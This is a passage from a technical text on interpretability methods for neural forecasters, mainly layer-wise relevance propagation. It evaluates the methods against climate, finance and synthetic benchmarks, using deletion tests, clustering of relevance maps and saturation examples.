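The similarity to the linear model reassured the researchers, who considered the ranking in line with the Japanese market. But the recurrent network forecast better than the linear model, with a mean absolute error of 0.0749 against 0.0803 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 against 0.45. Because the five bars are in nearly the same order for both models, they don't show what produced that improvement, which could be interactions between factors or changes over time.

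The paper also treats the LRP scores as a linear approximation of the network and tests that approximation as a forecasting model. Its error, 0.0765, was slightly larger than the network's, but its Sharpe ratio, 1.31, was higher. The larger error shows that the two do not give identical forecasts, so a chart of the approximation's terms does not divide the network's forecast exactly. The higher Sharpe ratio may mean that the approximation removed some noise, or the strategy may have done better by chance in those eight years.

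### Confident weather forecasts

Weather is hard to predict more than two weeks ahead, but some states of the ocean and atmosphere make it easier. Climate scientists call forecasts made in such states "forecasts of opportunity". A network that predicts one of two categories also assigns a probability to each. Researchers can use high probabilities to find these states, then apply LRP to see what those states have in common.

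Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, used a map of sea-surface temperatures to predict whether Seattle would be warmer or colder than normal three months later. Their network was right in 62 per cent of the 168 test months, and in 82 per cent of the 17 or so months when it was most confident (the top tenth). That is 14 correct forecasts out of 17, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 59 to 94 per cent. The interval would be wider if neighbouring months are alike.

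The researchers averaged the relevance maps of the 63 forecasts that were both correct and in the most confident tenth of the training and test months. A tenth of the 840 months is 84, so requiring correct forecasts probably removed about a quarter of the confident ones. The average map highlights the El Niño region of the tropical Pacific. The researchers call this region a dominant driver of predictability, but they note that the method alone does not account for causation.

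Selecting confident forecasts differs from selecting high ones because it includes confident predictions of cold as well as warmth. In a linear forecaster, this would be like combining the highest and lowest forecasts. The relevance from warm and cold cases does not cancel in the average, because LRP explains the score of whichever category the network chose. An ocean region that supports warm forecasts when it is warm and cold forecasts when it is cold has positive relevance in both. The combined map shows which regions support the forecasts, but not which ocean temperatures go with which forecast.

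In *Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network*, Mayer and Barnes (2021) applied the approach to forecasts three weeks ahead. Their network used maps of outgoing longwave radiation over the tropics to predict whether the pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere over the North Atlantic would be above or below normal. Outgoing longwave radiation is the infrared energy that leaves the Earth for space, and low values indicate high storm clouds. Accuracy rose as they raised the confidence threshold, which left fewer forecasts.

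They had expected this because of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a pair of stormy and dry areas that moves from the Indian Ocean into the central Pacific over 20 to 90 days. When it is active, forecasters already use it to predict weather in the northern hemisphere some weeks ahead. One relevance map highlighted a pattern resembling phases 3 and 4 of the oscillation, and another highlighted a pattern resembling phases 7 and 8, half a cycle away. Mayer and Barnes also drew the radiation anomalies on these maps, which lets a reader see whether the relevant areas were stormy or dry. Without the anomalies, the two maps could have looked similar.

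Averaged relevance maps have been proposed for judging whether confident forecasts deserve trust and for finding new sources of predictability. The maps' agreement with the Madden–Julian oscillation supports the first use, since the network could have been confident for reasons that make no physical sense. A previously unknown pattern would need more evidence, because there would be no established physics to compare it with.

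### Heatwaves in Indochina

Wei, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *XAI4EXTREMES*, averaged attributions over correctly predicted heatwaves. They used integrated gradients rather than LRP, after integrated gradients performed best of four attribution methods in their evaluation. Their transformer receives seven days of maps of 23 weather variables and classifies whether a heatwave follows in Indochina during the dry season (February to May). The dataset has 720 cases, with five ordinary cases for each heatwave.

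They kept only the correctly predicted heatwaves so that the attributions would describe patterns that lead to real events. The percentages they report imply the following numbers:

| Period | Heatwaves | Correctly predicted | Hit rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1972 | 21 | 11 | 52 |
| 1972–1984 | 31 | 11 | 35 |
| 1984–1997 | 26 | 15 | 58 |
| 1997–2010 | 18 | 9 | 50 |
| 2010–2022 | 24 | 16 | 67 |

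The averages cover the 62 heatwaves that the network classified correctly. Selecting every case it classified as a heatwave would have added only its two false alarms, whereas selecting every actual heatwave would have raised the number to 120. The results therefore describe the kind of heatwave that this network recognises. The 58 it missed may have had other precursors, and Wei and colleagues say that its performance can be significantly improved.

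Their main finding is that the temperature 11 to 12 kilometres up became more relevant in recent decades. They suggest that a warm upper atmosphere suppresses rising air and cloud, which lets more sunshine heat the ground. Their composites, which average the input values before heatwaves, show warming both at that height and near the surface, but relevance rises only for the upper level. This suggests that relevance does not simply follow any input with an upward trend.

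General warming could still explain the trend in relevance more simply than a change in what causes heatwaves. Scores from integrated gradients depend on how far an input is from its reference. With a fixed reference, a warming upper atmosphere would receive growing scores even if the network's response to it stayed the same. If average relevance rose equally on ordinary days from the same periods, the trend would reflect general warming rather than anything specific to heatwaves.

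Each average includes only nine to 16 heatwaves, which adds to the uncertainty. The hit rate varies between periods, so the selected events may not be comparable. The last period is also the test set, so the trend presumably compares events the network was trained on with events that were new to it.

### Different routes to a high forecast

Average relevance scores can describe a kind of case that does not exist. Suppose a network predicts 6 per cent for two groups of companies. Shares in the first group are cheap, and score 6 for value and 0 for momentum. Shares in the second have been rising, and score 0 for value and 6 for momentum. If the groups are the same size, both scores average 3. A reader would probably conclude that a high forecast requires a moderately cheap share with a moderately rising price, but no company in the sample fits that description.

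The weather studies contain milder cases of this. The average map from Barnes and colleagues highlights the tropical Pacific, but one of their two example maps highlights a small area of the eastern Pacific outside the tropics. *Testing the Reliability of Interpretable Neural Networks in Geoscience* (2019) trained a network to identify phases of the Madden–Julian oscillation. Its average maps agree well with an established index of the oscillation, but only the individual maps show how events differ.

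Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give an example from image recognition. A network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average relevance map for ships only highlighted the centre of the image. They developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find such differences in large datasets. It computes a relevance map for each image and measures how similar each pair of maps is. It then treats the maps as points in a network of similarities and finds groups using the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes this network. The position of a large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests how many well-separated groups there are.

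The researchers applied SpRAy to an older kind of image classifier that was good at recognising horses, and it found four groups of horse images. In one group the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two it lay on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. To confirm that the tag mattered, the researchers removed it from horse images, which weakened the classification, and added it to a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also revealed that a neural network was using the artificial padding at the borders of aeroplane images, which the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by eye.

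The tag formed two groups only because it appears in different places in upright and wide photographs. The groups therefore depend on how the analyst represents and compares the maps. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) recommends blurring and standardising the maps first, so that small shifts do not separate similar cases. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) aligns LRP maps of brain scans to a common template, clusters them, and averages the maps within each group. For a stock forecaster, each input already has a fixed place in the list, but the analyst must still decide whether to divide each company's scores by their total. Without that step, clustering may mainly separate very high forecasts from moderately high ones.

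The clustering method and the number of clusters are partly arbitrary choices. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues give no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering over other techniques. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls the number of clusters a critical decision and proposes a measure of how clearly the clusters separate, which analysts can use to rank the results for different classes.

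Clustering methods will also divide data that have no real groups. In the linear forecaster, the scores of cases with a forecast of 3 spread continuously around 2.4 and 0.6. K-means, a common clustering method, will split them into two groups if set to do so, one with average scores of 3.11 and −0.11 and another with 1.69 and 1.31. Every forecast comes from the same formula, even though the groups look like two strategies, one that relies on x1 alone and one that uses both inputs. A plot of the individual scores would show no gap between the groups. Changing the inputs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag, gives stronger evidence that a group reflects something the model does.

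### Checking the average

An interval shows how much an average could change with a different sample of cases. In the top fifth of the linear forecaster's forecasts, x2 has a mean score of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.92. The standard error would be 0.31, about half the mean, with nine cases (the smallest number in the heatwave study) and 0.05 with 390. These standard errors assume independent cases, but stocks in the same month share market conditions and neighbouring days share weather, so resampling whole months or weather events is safer.

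Such an interval treats the network as fixed. Training usually starts from random weights, and two equally accurate networks can use the inputs differently. To measure this variation, an analyst can retrain the network several times and repeat the calculation. Using the same cases for every network isolates the change in the explanations. If each network
selects its own top fifth instead, the results also include the change in which cases have high forecasts. An investor who will buy whatever the network ranks highest needs this second version. Monthly retraining, as in the factor models, already provides many networks, but the data also change from month to month.

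A composite of the inputs belongs next to the relevance chart, because average relevance does not show whether an input was high or low. If the weight of x2 in the linear forecaster were −1 instead of 1, its mean relevance in the top fifth would still be 0.63, since the formula squares the weight, but its average value would be −0.63 instead of 0.63. An investor can see from the composite whether the network's high forecasts go to companies with high or low leverage. The composite does not replace the relevance chart, because an input that the network does not use can still be unusually high in the selected cases if it is correlated with one that the network uses.

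## Tests where the correct attribution is known

If the longest bar in a relevance chart belongs to an input that should hardly matter, LRP may have divided the forecast badly, or the network may really depend on that input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that nobody can tell which from the chart alone. To find out, we need to know what each input truly contributed, which is usually called the ground truth.

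### Why real forecasts have no answer key

The later outcome does not reveal the correct attribution. If a share returns the 2 per cent that a network forecast, the total was right, but it could be divided among the inputs in many ways. Expert knowledge does not reveal the correct attribution either, because a network can forecast well from inputs an expert would ignore. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that if anyone had a correct explanation of a model, they would not need a method to produce one.

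Researchers invent a problem for which they can calculate the correct attribution. They choose a formula, generate inputs, compute the output for each case and train a network on the results until it reproduces the formula almost perfectly. Then they compute relevance scores for the network's outputs and compare them with each input's contribution in the formula.

The formula has to be one whose contributions nobody would dispute. A product is unsuitable. If a formula multiplies inputs of 2 and 3 to get 6, there is no fact of the matter about how much of the 6 belongs to each. A sum of separate functions works better:

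F = C1(x1) + C2(x2) + C3(x3) + …

The first input contributes C1(x1), whatever shape C1 has. However, F alone does not determine the contributions uniquely, since adding 5 to C1 and subtracting 5 from C2 would leave F unchanged. Requiring every function to be zero at an input of zero removes this ambiguity and makes the all-zero input the reference.

In an earlier, less demanding test, Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models for which the relative importance of the features was known, then compared attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. This can expose methods that mark unimportant features as important, and some widely used methods turned out to be prone to this error. But the test doesn't provide a correct score for each input.

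### A climate formula built from sums

The correct attribution is fully known for the artificial climate data on which alpha 1, beta 0 gave positive relevance to the Atlantic. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies, which are departures from the normal temperature for the season. Each map has 458 grid points, and the correlations between points match those in real observations. The output represents the climate of some region and is the sum of 458 functions, one for each point. Each function consists of six straight segments with different slopes, which are random but similar at neighbouring points.

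A network with six hidden layers learned the formula from 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000 it explained slightly more than 99 per cent of the variance in the output, whereas a linear regression explained 65 per cent. For each test map, the researchers correlated the scores at the 458 points with the true contributions:

| Model and method | Cases | Correlation with the true contributions |
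|---|---|---|
| Network, LRP-0 (their LRP-z) | 100,000 | about 0.8 on average |
| Network, gradient times input, integrated gradients or occlusion | 100,000 | about 0.8 on average |
| Network, gradient | 100,000 | close to 0 on average |
| Linear regression, gradient times input | 100,000 | about 0.55 on average |
| Network, LRP-0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Network, gradient | 1 | −0.08 |
| Network, alpha 1, beta 0 | 1 | 0.58, with the sizes of the true contributions |

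Occlusion sets one input to zero and measures how much the forecast changes. The 0.58 correlation for alpha 1, beta 0 is easy to misquote because it describes a single map and ignores the signs of the true contributions. For all 100,000 maps, Mamalakis and colleagues show only that the rule's correlations are systematically lower than those of LRP-0.

The gradient's result does not indicate a fault, because this key lists contributions, not sensitivities. There is little reason to expect the two to be similar when the slopes are random and the anomalies are negative as often as positive.

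A correlation of 0.8 is high for an explanation, but it leaves about a third of the variance in the true contributions unaccounted for. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would stay the same if LRP doubled every score. The test therefore supports statements about which regions contributed more, but gives little evidence about whether a score of 3 points should have been 2.

### Circles and squares

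The same group then studied convolutional networks, in which each neuron in the lower layers takes input from only a small patch of the image. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) drew the outlines of circles and squares on images of 65 by 65 pixels, setting pixels on an outline to 1 and all others to 0. They trained the network on 450,000 images to decide whether the circles or the squares covered more pixels, and it classified slightly more than 99 per cent of another 50,000 correctly. Relative to a blank image, the correct attribution for the answer "squares" gives every pixel of a square the same positive value and every pixel of a circle the same negative value.

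| Method | Correlation with the answer key |
|---|---|
| Composite LRP | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Composite LRP with the flat rule in the lowest layers | about 0.7 |
| LRP-0, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 and Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks, and PatternAttribution tries to separate the informative part of an input from the rest before assigning scores. The two methods in the last row are equivalent in ReLU networks when the output is positive. The correlations come from a few example images. The researchers also computed correlations for many more images and report the same order, with composite LRP highest and alpha 1, beta 0 lowest, but they do not show those figures.

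One example image has two squares with 270 pixels in total and a circle with 180. The network correctly answered "squares", and the circle counted against that answer. The alpha 1, beta 0 rule gave all three shapes positive scores. When the researchers asked why the network had rejected a category, the same rule gave every shape a negative score. The rule located the right pixels each time, and its low correlation comes from the signs.

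LRP-0, by contrast, mostly gets the signs right, but its map is speckled because the gradient in a deep network changes erratically from one pixel to the next. The composite uses LRP-0 in the last layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, and alpha 1, beta 0 in the convolutional layers below. The upper layers determine which parts of the image count for and against the answer, and the lower layers pass those signs down and spread the relevance smoothly. Mixing signs presumably does less harm in the lower layers because a small patch usually contains part of only one shape.

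The composite may score higher partly because of how the answer key is built. The key gives all pixels of a square the same value, so a method that smooths its scores will match it better. But a trained network may not treat those pixels alike. If it tells squares from circles mainly by their corners, for example, uneven scores would describe it more accurately.

The researchers also applied the kind of shift that Kindermans and colleagues had used on handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the outlines became 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the biases to match. LRP-0, the alpha-1, beta-0 rule and the composite now gave the bodies of the shapes no relevance and mostly highlighted their edges. A network trained from scratch on the shifted images produced very similar maps. The maps from the composite with the flat rule did not change, since that rule does not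 use input values. Nor did the maps from Deep SHAP or PatternAttribution, which take the range of the training data into account.

Mamalakis and colleagues call this problem "ignorant to zero input". It is also a mismatch of references, because after the shift an all-zero image is completely filled with outline, while the correct attribution is still measured from an empty background. The coding of a forecaster's inputs can cause the same problem. If an indicator were coded 0 for "pays a dividend" and −1 for "does not", LRP-0 could never assign it relevance for a company that pays one.

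To see whether these problems occur in practice, the researchers trained a second network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, in simulated weather maps. Experts had outlined the rivers, but the researchers did not treat the outlines as the correct attribution because the network might rely on something outside them. This network was nearly twice as deep as the first and was right only 62 per cent of the time. LRP-0 maps were too noisy to interpret, while the composite and Deep SHAP highlighted the winds associated with the rivers. The researchers recommend interpreting the results of several methods together, taking into account each method's known weaknesses.

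### A network that imitates the Lorenz equations

Sums of separate functions leave out interactions, which are a main reason for using a neural network at all. Higgs and colleagues, in a preprint submitted to a journal, test explanations on the Lorenz-63 system, where the inputs do interact:

dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

Over time, the state (x, y, z) traces a butterfly-shaped path with two lobes. The state circles in one lobe for a while and then crosses to the other. A small disturbance usually stays small within a lobe, but in the crossing region between the lobes, a small change in x or y can determine which lobe the state ends up in. The network receives the current state and forecasts the state 0.25 time units later.

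Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate how the true system responds to a small change in each variable. Meteorologists call this calculation a tangent-linear model. From it they built three references without using the network:

| Reference | How it is computed from the equations | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The change in the later state for a very small change in a starting variable | Gradient |
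| State-weighted | That sensitivity times the variable's value | Gradient times input, LRP |
| Path-integrated | The average sensitivity on the way from the mean state, times the distance from the mean | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |

The network's explanations were compared with each reference at 500 states. One measure is how often the signs agree, excluding the smallest quarter of the reference values. Another is the correlation between the sizes of the scores.

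| Measure | Matched reference | Mismatched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of signs | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Correlation of sizes | 0.86 to 0.99, without alpha 1, beta 0 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

Signs agree fairly well even with the wrong reference, but sizes do not. Higgs and colleagues say the signs agree because the Lorenz equations fix the signs of the sensitivities. Comparing LRP with the sensitivity reference would suggest that it gets the sizes badly wrong, although it comes close to the reference for the kind of question it answers. The researchers therefore treat each reference as a ground truth only for the methods it matches.

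The high matched figures are better evidence for the network than for the methods, because each reference applies the same formula as the method it checks, with the true sensitivities in place of the network's. Good agreement shows that the network's sensitivities are similar to the true ones, but it cannot show that multiplying a sensitivity by the variable's value is the right way to attribute a forecast.

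Alpha 1, beta 0 agreed less with gradient times input than the other LRP rules did. Its signed scores had a correlation of 0.68 with gradient times input, against 0.95 for both LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma. For absolute scores, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.90. In the published maps, alpha 1, beta 0 is applied only to the layer before the output, and LRP-epsilon is applied everywhere else. If the correlations come from the same configuration, changing the rule in that one layer was enough to cause the difference. Because these correlations compare explanations with one another, a low one shows that a rule measures something different but does not by itself show that its scores are wrong.

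The review in the same paper shows that such references rarely exist in practice. Tao and colleagues (2024) found that a modified LSTM for river flow gave more relevance to rainfall than a standard LSTM did, and took this as a sign that it had learned more meaningful relations. Hoffman and colleagues (2025) explained forecasts of Arctic sea-ice motion with alpha 1, beta 0 in the convolutional layers and LRP-epsilon elsewhere, which is close to the composite that did best on circles and squares. The scores agreed with known drivers such as the wind. In both studies, experts had to judge whether the pattern was plausible, because nobody knows how much relevance rainfall or wind should have received.

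### When the network departs from the formula

All tests with trained networks face the same objection. The attribution treated as correct comes from the formula that generated the data, but LRP explains the network. If the network solves the task in some other way, a faithful explanation will differ from that attribution and receive a lower score. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises this objection against synthetic datasets in general, since nothing guarantees that the network uses the features the designers intended. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which a small trained network's decision regions do not agree with the importance scores taken from the formula behind its data.

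Mamalakis and colleagues used a million maps so that the network would come very close to the formula, and they consider the comparison fair only under that condition. Their occlusion results can be used to check how close it came. In a sum of separate functions, setting one input to zero removes exactly that input's contribution, so occlusion would score a perfect 1 on a network that computed the formula exactly. It averaged about 0.8, and the shortfall must come from the network's departure from the formula.

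LRP-0 has an additional source of error here. Suppose a point's function has a slope of 1 up to an anomaly of 1 and a slope of 3 beyond it. At an anomaly of 2, the true contribution is 1 + 3 = 4. LRP-0 would multiply the local slope by the value and assign 3 × 2 = 6, even if the network had learned the function perfectly. But LRP-0's average was about the same as occlusion's, so this error seems to have mattered little compared with the network's own departures from the formula.

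The linear regression confirms that the score depends on the model as well as the method. Gradient times input divides a linear model's output exactly among its inputs, but it scored only 0.55 here because the regression approximated the formula poorly.

The tests are still informative despite these problems. Within each test, all the methods explained the same network, so its departures from the key probably do not explain the gap between correlations of 0.8 or 0.9 and 0.1. The sign errors of alpha 1, beta 0 also follow from its formula and appeared in both benchmarks. Small gaps are less reliable, since a method's errors might happen to offset the network's. A correlation of 0.8 also does not mean that LRP is 80 per cent accurate, since a better-trained network might have raised it.

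One way to close the gap is to set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev, 2023) does this for a convolutional classifier. Its first layer detects small patterns, and later layers combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The correct attribution follows from the weights, so it describes what the network does. Two popular gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, each had a precision of 0.7 for pixels that raised the score of the correct class, but only 0.44 and 0.47, respectively, for pixels that lowered it.

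One drawback of this design, which Brandt and colleagues concede, is that trained models are closer in complexity to the networks people use. They also had to decide how to assign credit where the weights did not determine it. Where either of two patterns was enough, they divided the credit between the ones present, and they left out some cases in which the absence of such a pattern made the credit ambiguous. The running example is also a hand-built network with known weights, and LRP-0 and exact Shapley values still divide its forecast differently. When inputs interact, dividing the output among them requires a convention, even if we know exactly what the network computes.

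An analyst can adapt these designs to a particular forecaster by keeping the real inputs, replacing the actual returns with a known sum of functions of those inputs plus realistic noise, and retraining the same kind of network. The analyst then scores both LRP and occlusion against the formula. If both score badly, the network has probably not learned the formula. If only LRP scores badly, the problem is more likely to be the propagation rule.

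### What forecast skill settles

When inputs are correlated, a network can explain 99 per cent of the variance and still get the contributions noticeably wrong. Suppose the true output is 2·x1 but a network has learned x1 + x2, where both inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.99, the network explains 99.5 per cent of the variance. When both inputs are 1, the true contributions are 2 and 0, but a perfect explanation of the network gives 1 and 1. If the inputs were independent, the same network would explain only 50 per cent of the variance, and the mistake would be obvious from its forecasts.

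Neighbouring ocean temperatures are correlated in this way. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, strengthened the correlations in such synthetic data step by step and trained several networks at each step. The explanations differed more between networks as the correlations grew, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the networks had learned different patterns for the same task. Scores for groups of points matched the formula better than scores for single points. The two-input example shows why, since the pair's total is 2 under both the formula and the network.

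The Lorenz-63 study found a second way in which forecast skill can fail to indicate correct relations. Higgs and colleagues measured, at each state, how much more strongly the equations stretch a disturbance in one direction than in another. The stretching is very uneven in the unstable crossing region and more even in the stable lobes. For six of the seven methods, explanations agreed better with the matched reference where the stretching was more uneven, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.80 in magnitude. Forecast errors were also larger there, so agreement was poorest in the stable lobes, where the network forecast best.

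The objection about answer keys does not weaken this finding, because the gradient is one of the methods that show the pattern. A network's gradient describes exactly how its output responds to a small change in its input, so where the gradient differs from the true sensitivity, the network has learned the wrong response.

In the lobes, a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well, because errors do not grow quickly there. Suppose the true sensitivity to some variable is 0.1 in a lobe and 5 in the crossing region, and the network's is too low by 0.2 in both places. The resulting forecast errors are equally small, but the network's sensitivity is off by only 4 per cent in the crossing region and has the wrong sign in the lobe. This is also a reason for some caution about the result, since the researchers' measure compares the direction of the scores and not their absolute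 size, so the same small error counts for more where the true sensitivities are small. The link between uneven stretching and forecast error is also weak, with a rank correlation of 0.23. The study shows that a network can forecast a small chaotic system well without learning the correct relations between its variables. According to Higgs and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether this also happens in operational weather models.

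High skill on new cases shows that the network's outputs are close to the truth for inputs like those in the test. It also rules out models as crude as the linear regression in the climate benchmark. But it shows that the network responds correctly to each input only if the inputs vary independently and a wrong response to any of them would noticeably reduce skill. Company measures such as return on equity and return on assets tend to move together, so accurate forecasts of returns don't show which of them the network uses.

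For real weather, physical models can provide an approximate check. Higgs and colleagues describe two comparisons that used gradients, not LRP. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that a neural network and a physics-based model traced the strengthening of the storm Xynthia to the same narrow filament of moist air. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, were numerically exact but overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold and lacked the upstream pattern expected from physics.

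## Tests of whether relevance follows what the network uses

Tests of faithfulness compare relevance scores with the network's behaviour. Unlike synthetic benchmarks, they do not require a known formula, so they also work on forecasters trained on real data.

### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

The most common test of faithfulness is the deletion test:

1. Rank the inputs of one case by relevance.
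2. Replace the highest-ranked inputs with a neutral value, such as zero or the mean, and run the network again.
3. Measure how far the forecast moves.
4. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen inputs, and compare the two changes.

In the running example at (2, 1, 1), the forecast is 2. Setting one input at a time to zero gives:

| Deleted input | New forecast | Change | LRP-0 score | Alpha 1, beta 0 score |
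|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| x2 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| x3 | 5 | +3 | −3 | 0 |

Deleting an input at random changes the forecast by 2.67 points on average, ignoring direction. LRP-0 does better than random in this case, because it scores x2 highest and deleting x2 changes the forecast by 3 points. The alpha 1, beta 0 rule does worse than random, because it scores x1 highest and deleting x1 changes the forecast by only 2 points.

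Each LRP-0 score here matches the effect of deleting that input alone, but the scores do not predict the effect of deleting several inputs at once. The scores of x1 and x2 add up to 5, yet deleting both lowers the forecast by only 3 because the first hidden neuron switches off.

The replacement value is the baseline against which the test measures an input's effect. A test that replaces inputs with zero uses the same baseline as LRP-0, so it suits LRP-0 better than a method with a different baseline.

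### The 1987 storm in a weather model

Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, applied a deletion test to Aurora, a large transformer that forecasts the atmosphere. They used its small version and a single event, the Great Storm of 1987 in north-west Europe. With LRP-epsilon (ε = 0.25), the relevance for temperature, wind and sea-level pressure lay mainly on the storm's head and fronts.

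They then masked the 1 per cent of pixels with the highest relevance in a sector covering the North Atlantic and most of Europe. This changed the forecast of sea-level pressure by a mean squared difference of 53,000, which is 3.31 times the 16,000 for random masking. The square roots of these figures, which give the typical change in pressure, differ by a factor of only 1.8. If the figures are in squared pascals, the typical changes are about 2.3 and 1.3 hectopascals.

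Kasteleyn and Lucic write that masking the relevant regions degrades the forecast. But they compare the masked forecast with the unmasked one, not with the observed weather, so their ratio measures the regions' influence on the forecast rather than its accuracy. They also start LRP from the activations that represent Europe in the middle of the network, not from the pressure forecast, so the scores do not divide that forecast among the inputs. The test shows that inputs which feed those activations also affect the predicted pressure.

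For this storm, the relevance map located influential pixels better than chance. That is a low standard because many random pixels in such a large sector lie far from the storm, so a map that marked everything near the storm might also have beaten them. Random pixels from the storm's surroundings, or the pixels with the strongest winds, would have been a harder comparison. The study does not give the number of random masks, so readers cannot judge how much the 3.31 would vary between draws.

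Kasteleyn and Lucic acknowledge that one storm is only a starting point. Their conclusion that the model does not rely on fixed geography as a shortcut can hold at most for the storm, because their map for an ordinary day, 1 January 2020, shows relevance on fixed features such as Scandinavia.

### Inputs unlike any training case

Masking can change a forecast even when the masked values carried no important information, because the network may respond erratically to an input that is unlike anything in its training data. Kasteleyn and Lucic had this problem when they masked more than about 5 per cent of the pixels, which disrupted the network regardless of which pixels they chose.

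Weather fields make the problem worse because pressure, wind and temperature constrain one another. If the mask inserts average pressure at the centre of a deep storm, it creates a steep pressure gradient without the winds that would accompany it. The same mask over a calm sea changes little. Masking highly relevant storm pixels could therefore have a larger effect on the forecast partly because it produces a less realistic atmosphere.

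One solution is to replace deleted inputs with realistic values. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) did this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, where they knew the exact distribution of the data because they had generated it. With real data, an analyst has to estimate which values are plausible given the other inputs. If return on equity and return on assets move closely together, a plausible replacement for one will be close to its original value. Making this replacement will then barely change the forecast, even if the network gives that input a large weight.

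Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a different solution called ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked inputs from both the training and the test data and trains a new network. A large loss of accuracy means that the removed inputs held information that the rest could not replace. Training on the masked data makes them familiar to the new network, but Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) object in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that this network may use different inputs from the original. If two inputs carry the same information and the original network uses only one, the new network can switch to the other without losing accuracy. A faithful explanation of the original network would then appear to fail because the data are redundant.

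Turbé and colleagues instead add masking to the network's training. They replace random blocks of one to seven consecutive time steps with noise, covering up to 80 per cent of a series. In the test, they use the same kind of noise to replace the steps with the highest relevance. This avoids retraining after deletion, but an analyst who receives a finished forecaster cannot use the method without creating a different network. Training with noise also does not restore the physical balance between fields that deletion disrupts.

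Grouped deletion changes related inputs together, such as all measures of profitability or the pressure and wind in one region. This reduces inconsistencies among those inputs and shows whether the network uses the information they share, but not which of them it uses. A replaced region may still not match its surroundings at the edges.

### Saturation

Grouped deletion is also necessary when either of two inputs is enough to produce the full forecast. Consider this network:

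forecast = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

For positive inputs, the forecast rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, then saturates, meaning it stays at 1. The inputs might be two warning signs, either of which is enough for the network to predict a recession with certainty.

At (1, 1), the hidden neuron's sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so its activation is zero and the forecast is 1. The inactive neuron receives no relevance, so LRP-0 gives both inputs a score of zero and leaves the entire forecast with the output bias. Yet setting both inputs to zero lowers the forecast from 1 to 0. The other main propagation rules also pass no relevance to an inactive neuron, so they have the same problem.

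Deleting one input at a time would not reveal the problem, because the forecast is still 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each deletion seems to confirm the score of zero. Only deleting both inputs shows that the forecast depends on the pair. With an all-zero reference, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input 0.5.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes saturation as the result of applying a method in a region where the gradient is uninformative. The zero scores are correct for small changes, because a slightly weaker warning sign would leave the forecast at 1. They are misleading only if read as showing that the network does not use the inputs.

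Saturation can distort relevance scores averaged over high-forecast cases, because the cases with the strongest evidence can contribute nothing to the average. At (0.5, 0.49), the forecast is 0.99 and LRP-0 gives scores of 0.5 and 0.49. At (0.5, 0.51), the forecast is 1 and both scores are zero. A large share of relevance in the biases is a reason to check for saturation, though biases can receive relevance for other reasons.

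### Benchmarks on time series

Ismail and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on synthetic classification tasks. Most of their series had 50 features over 50 time steps, and the two classes differed only in a known block of values. They tested recurrent networks, transformers and temporal convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters along a series), and reported results only for networks with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

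The methods usually found the informative time steps but could not distinguish the informative features within them. If one feature had a high score at a given time, almost all the others did too. In finance, the scores might correctly mark March as important but fail to show whether earnings or momentum mattered that month.

Deleting the highest-scored values often lowered accuracy little more than deleting random ones. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy were among the worst at identifying the values known to contain the signal. A steep fall shows that the network needed some of the deleted values, but a method can cause one while also giving high scores to many useless values. The known positions of the signal are also an imperfect standard, because a network may need only part of the signal.

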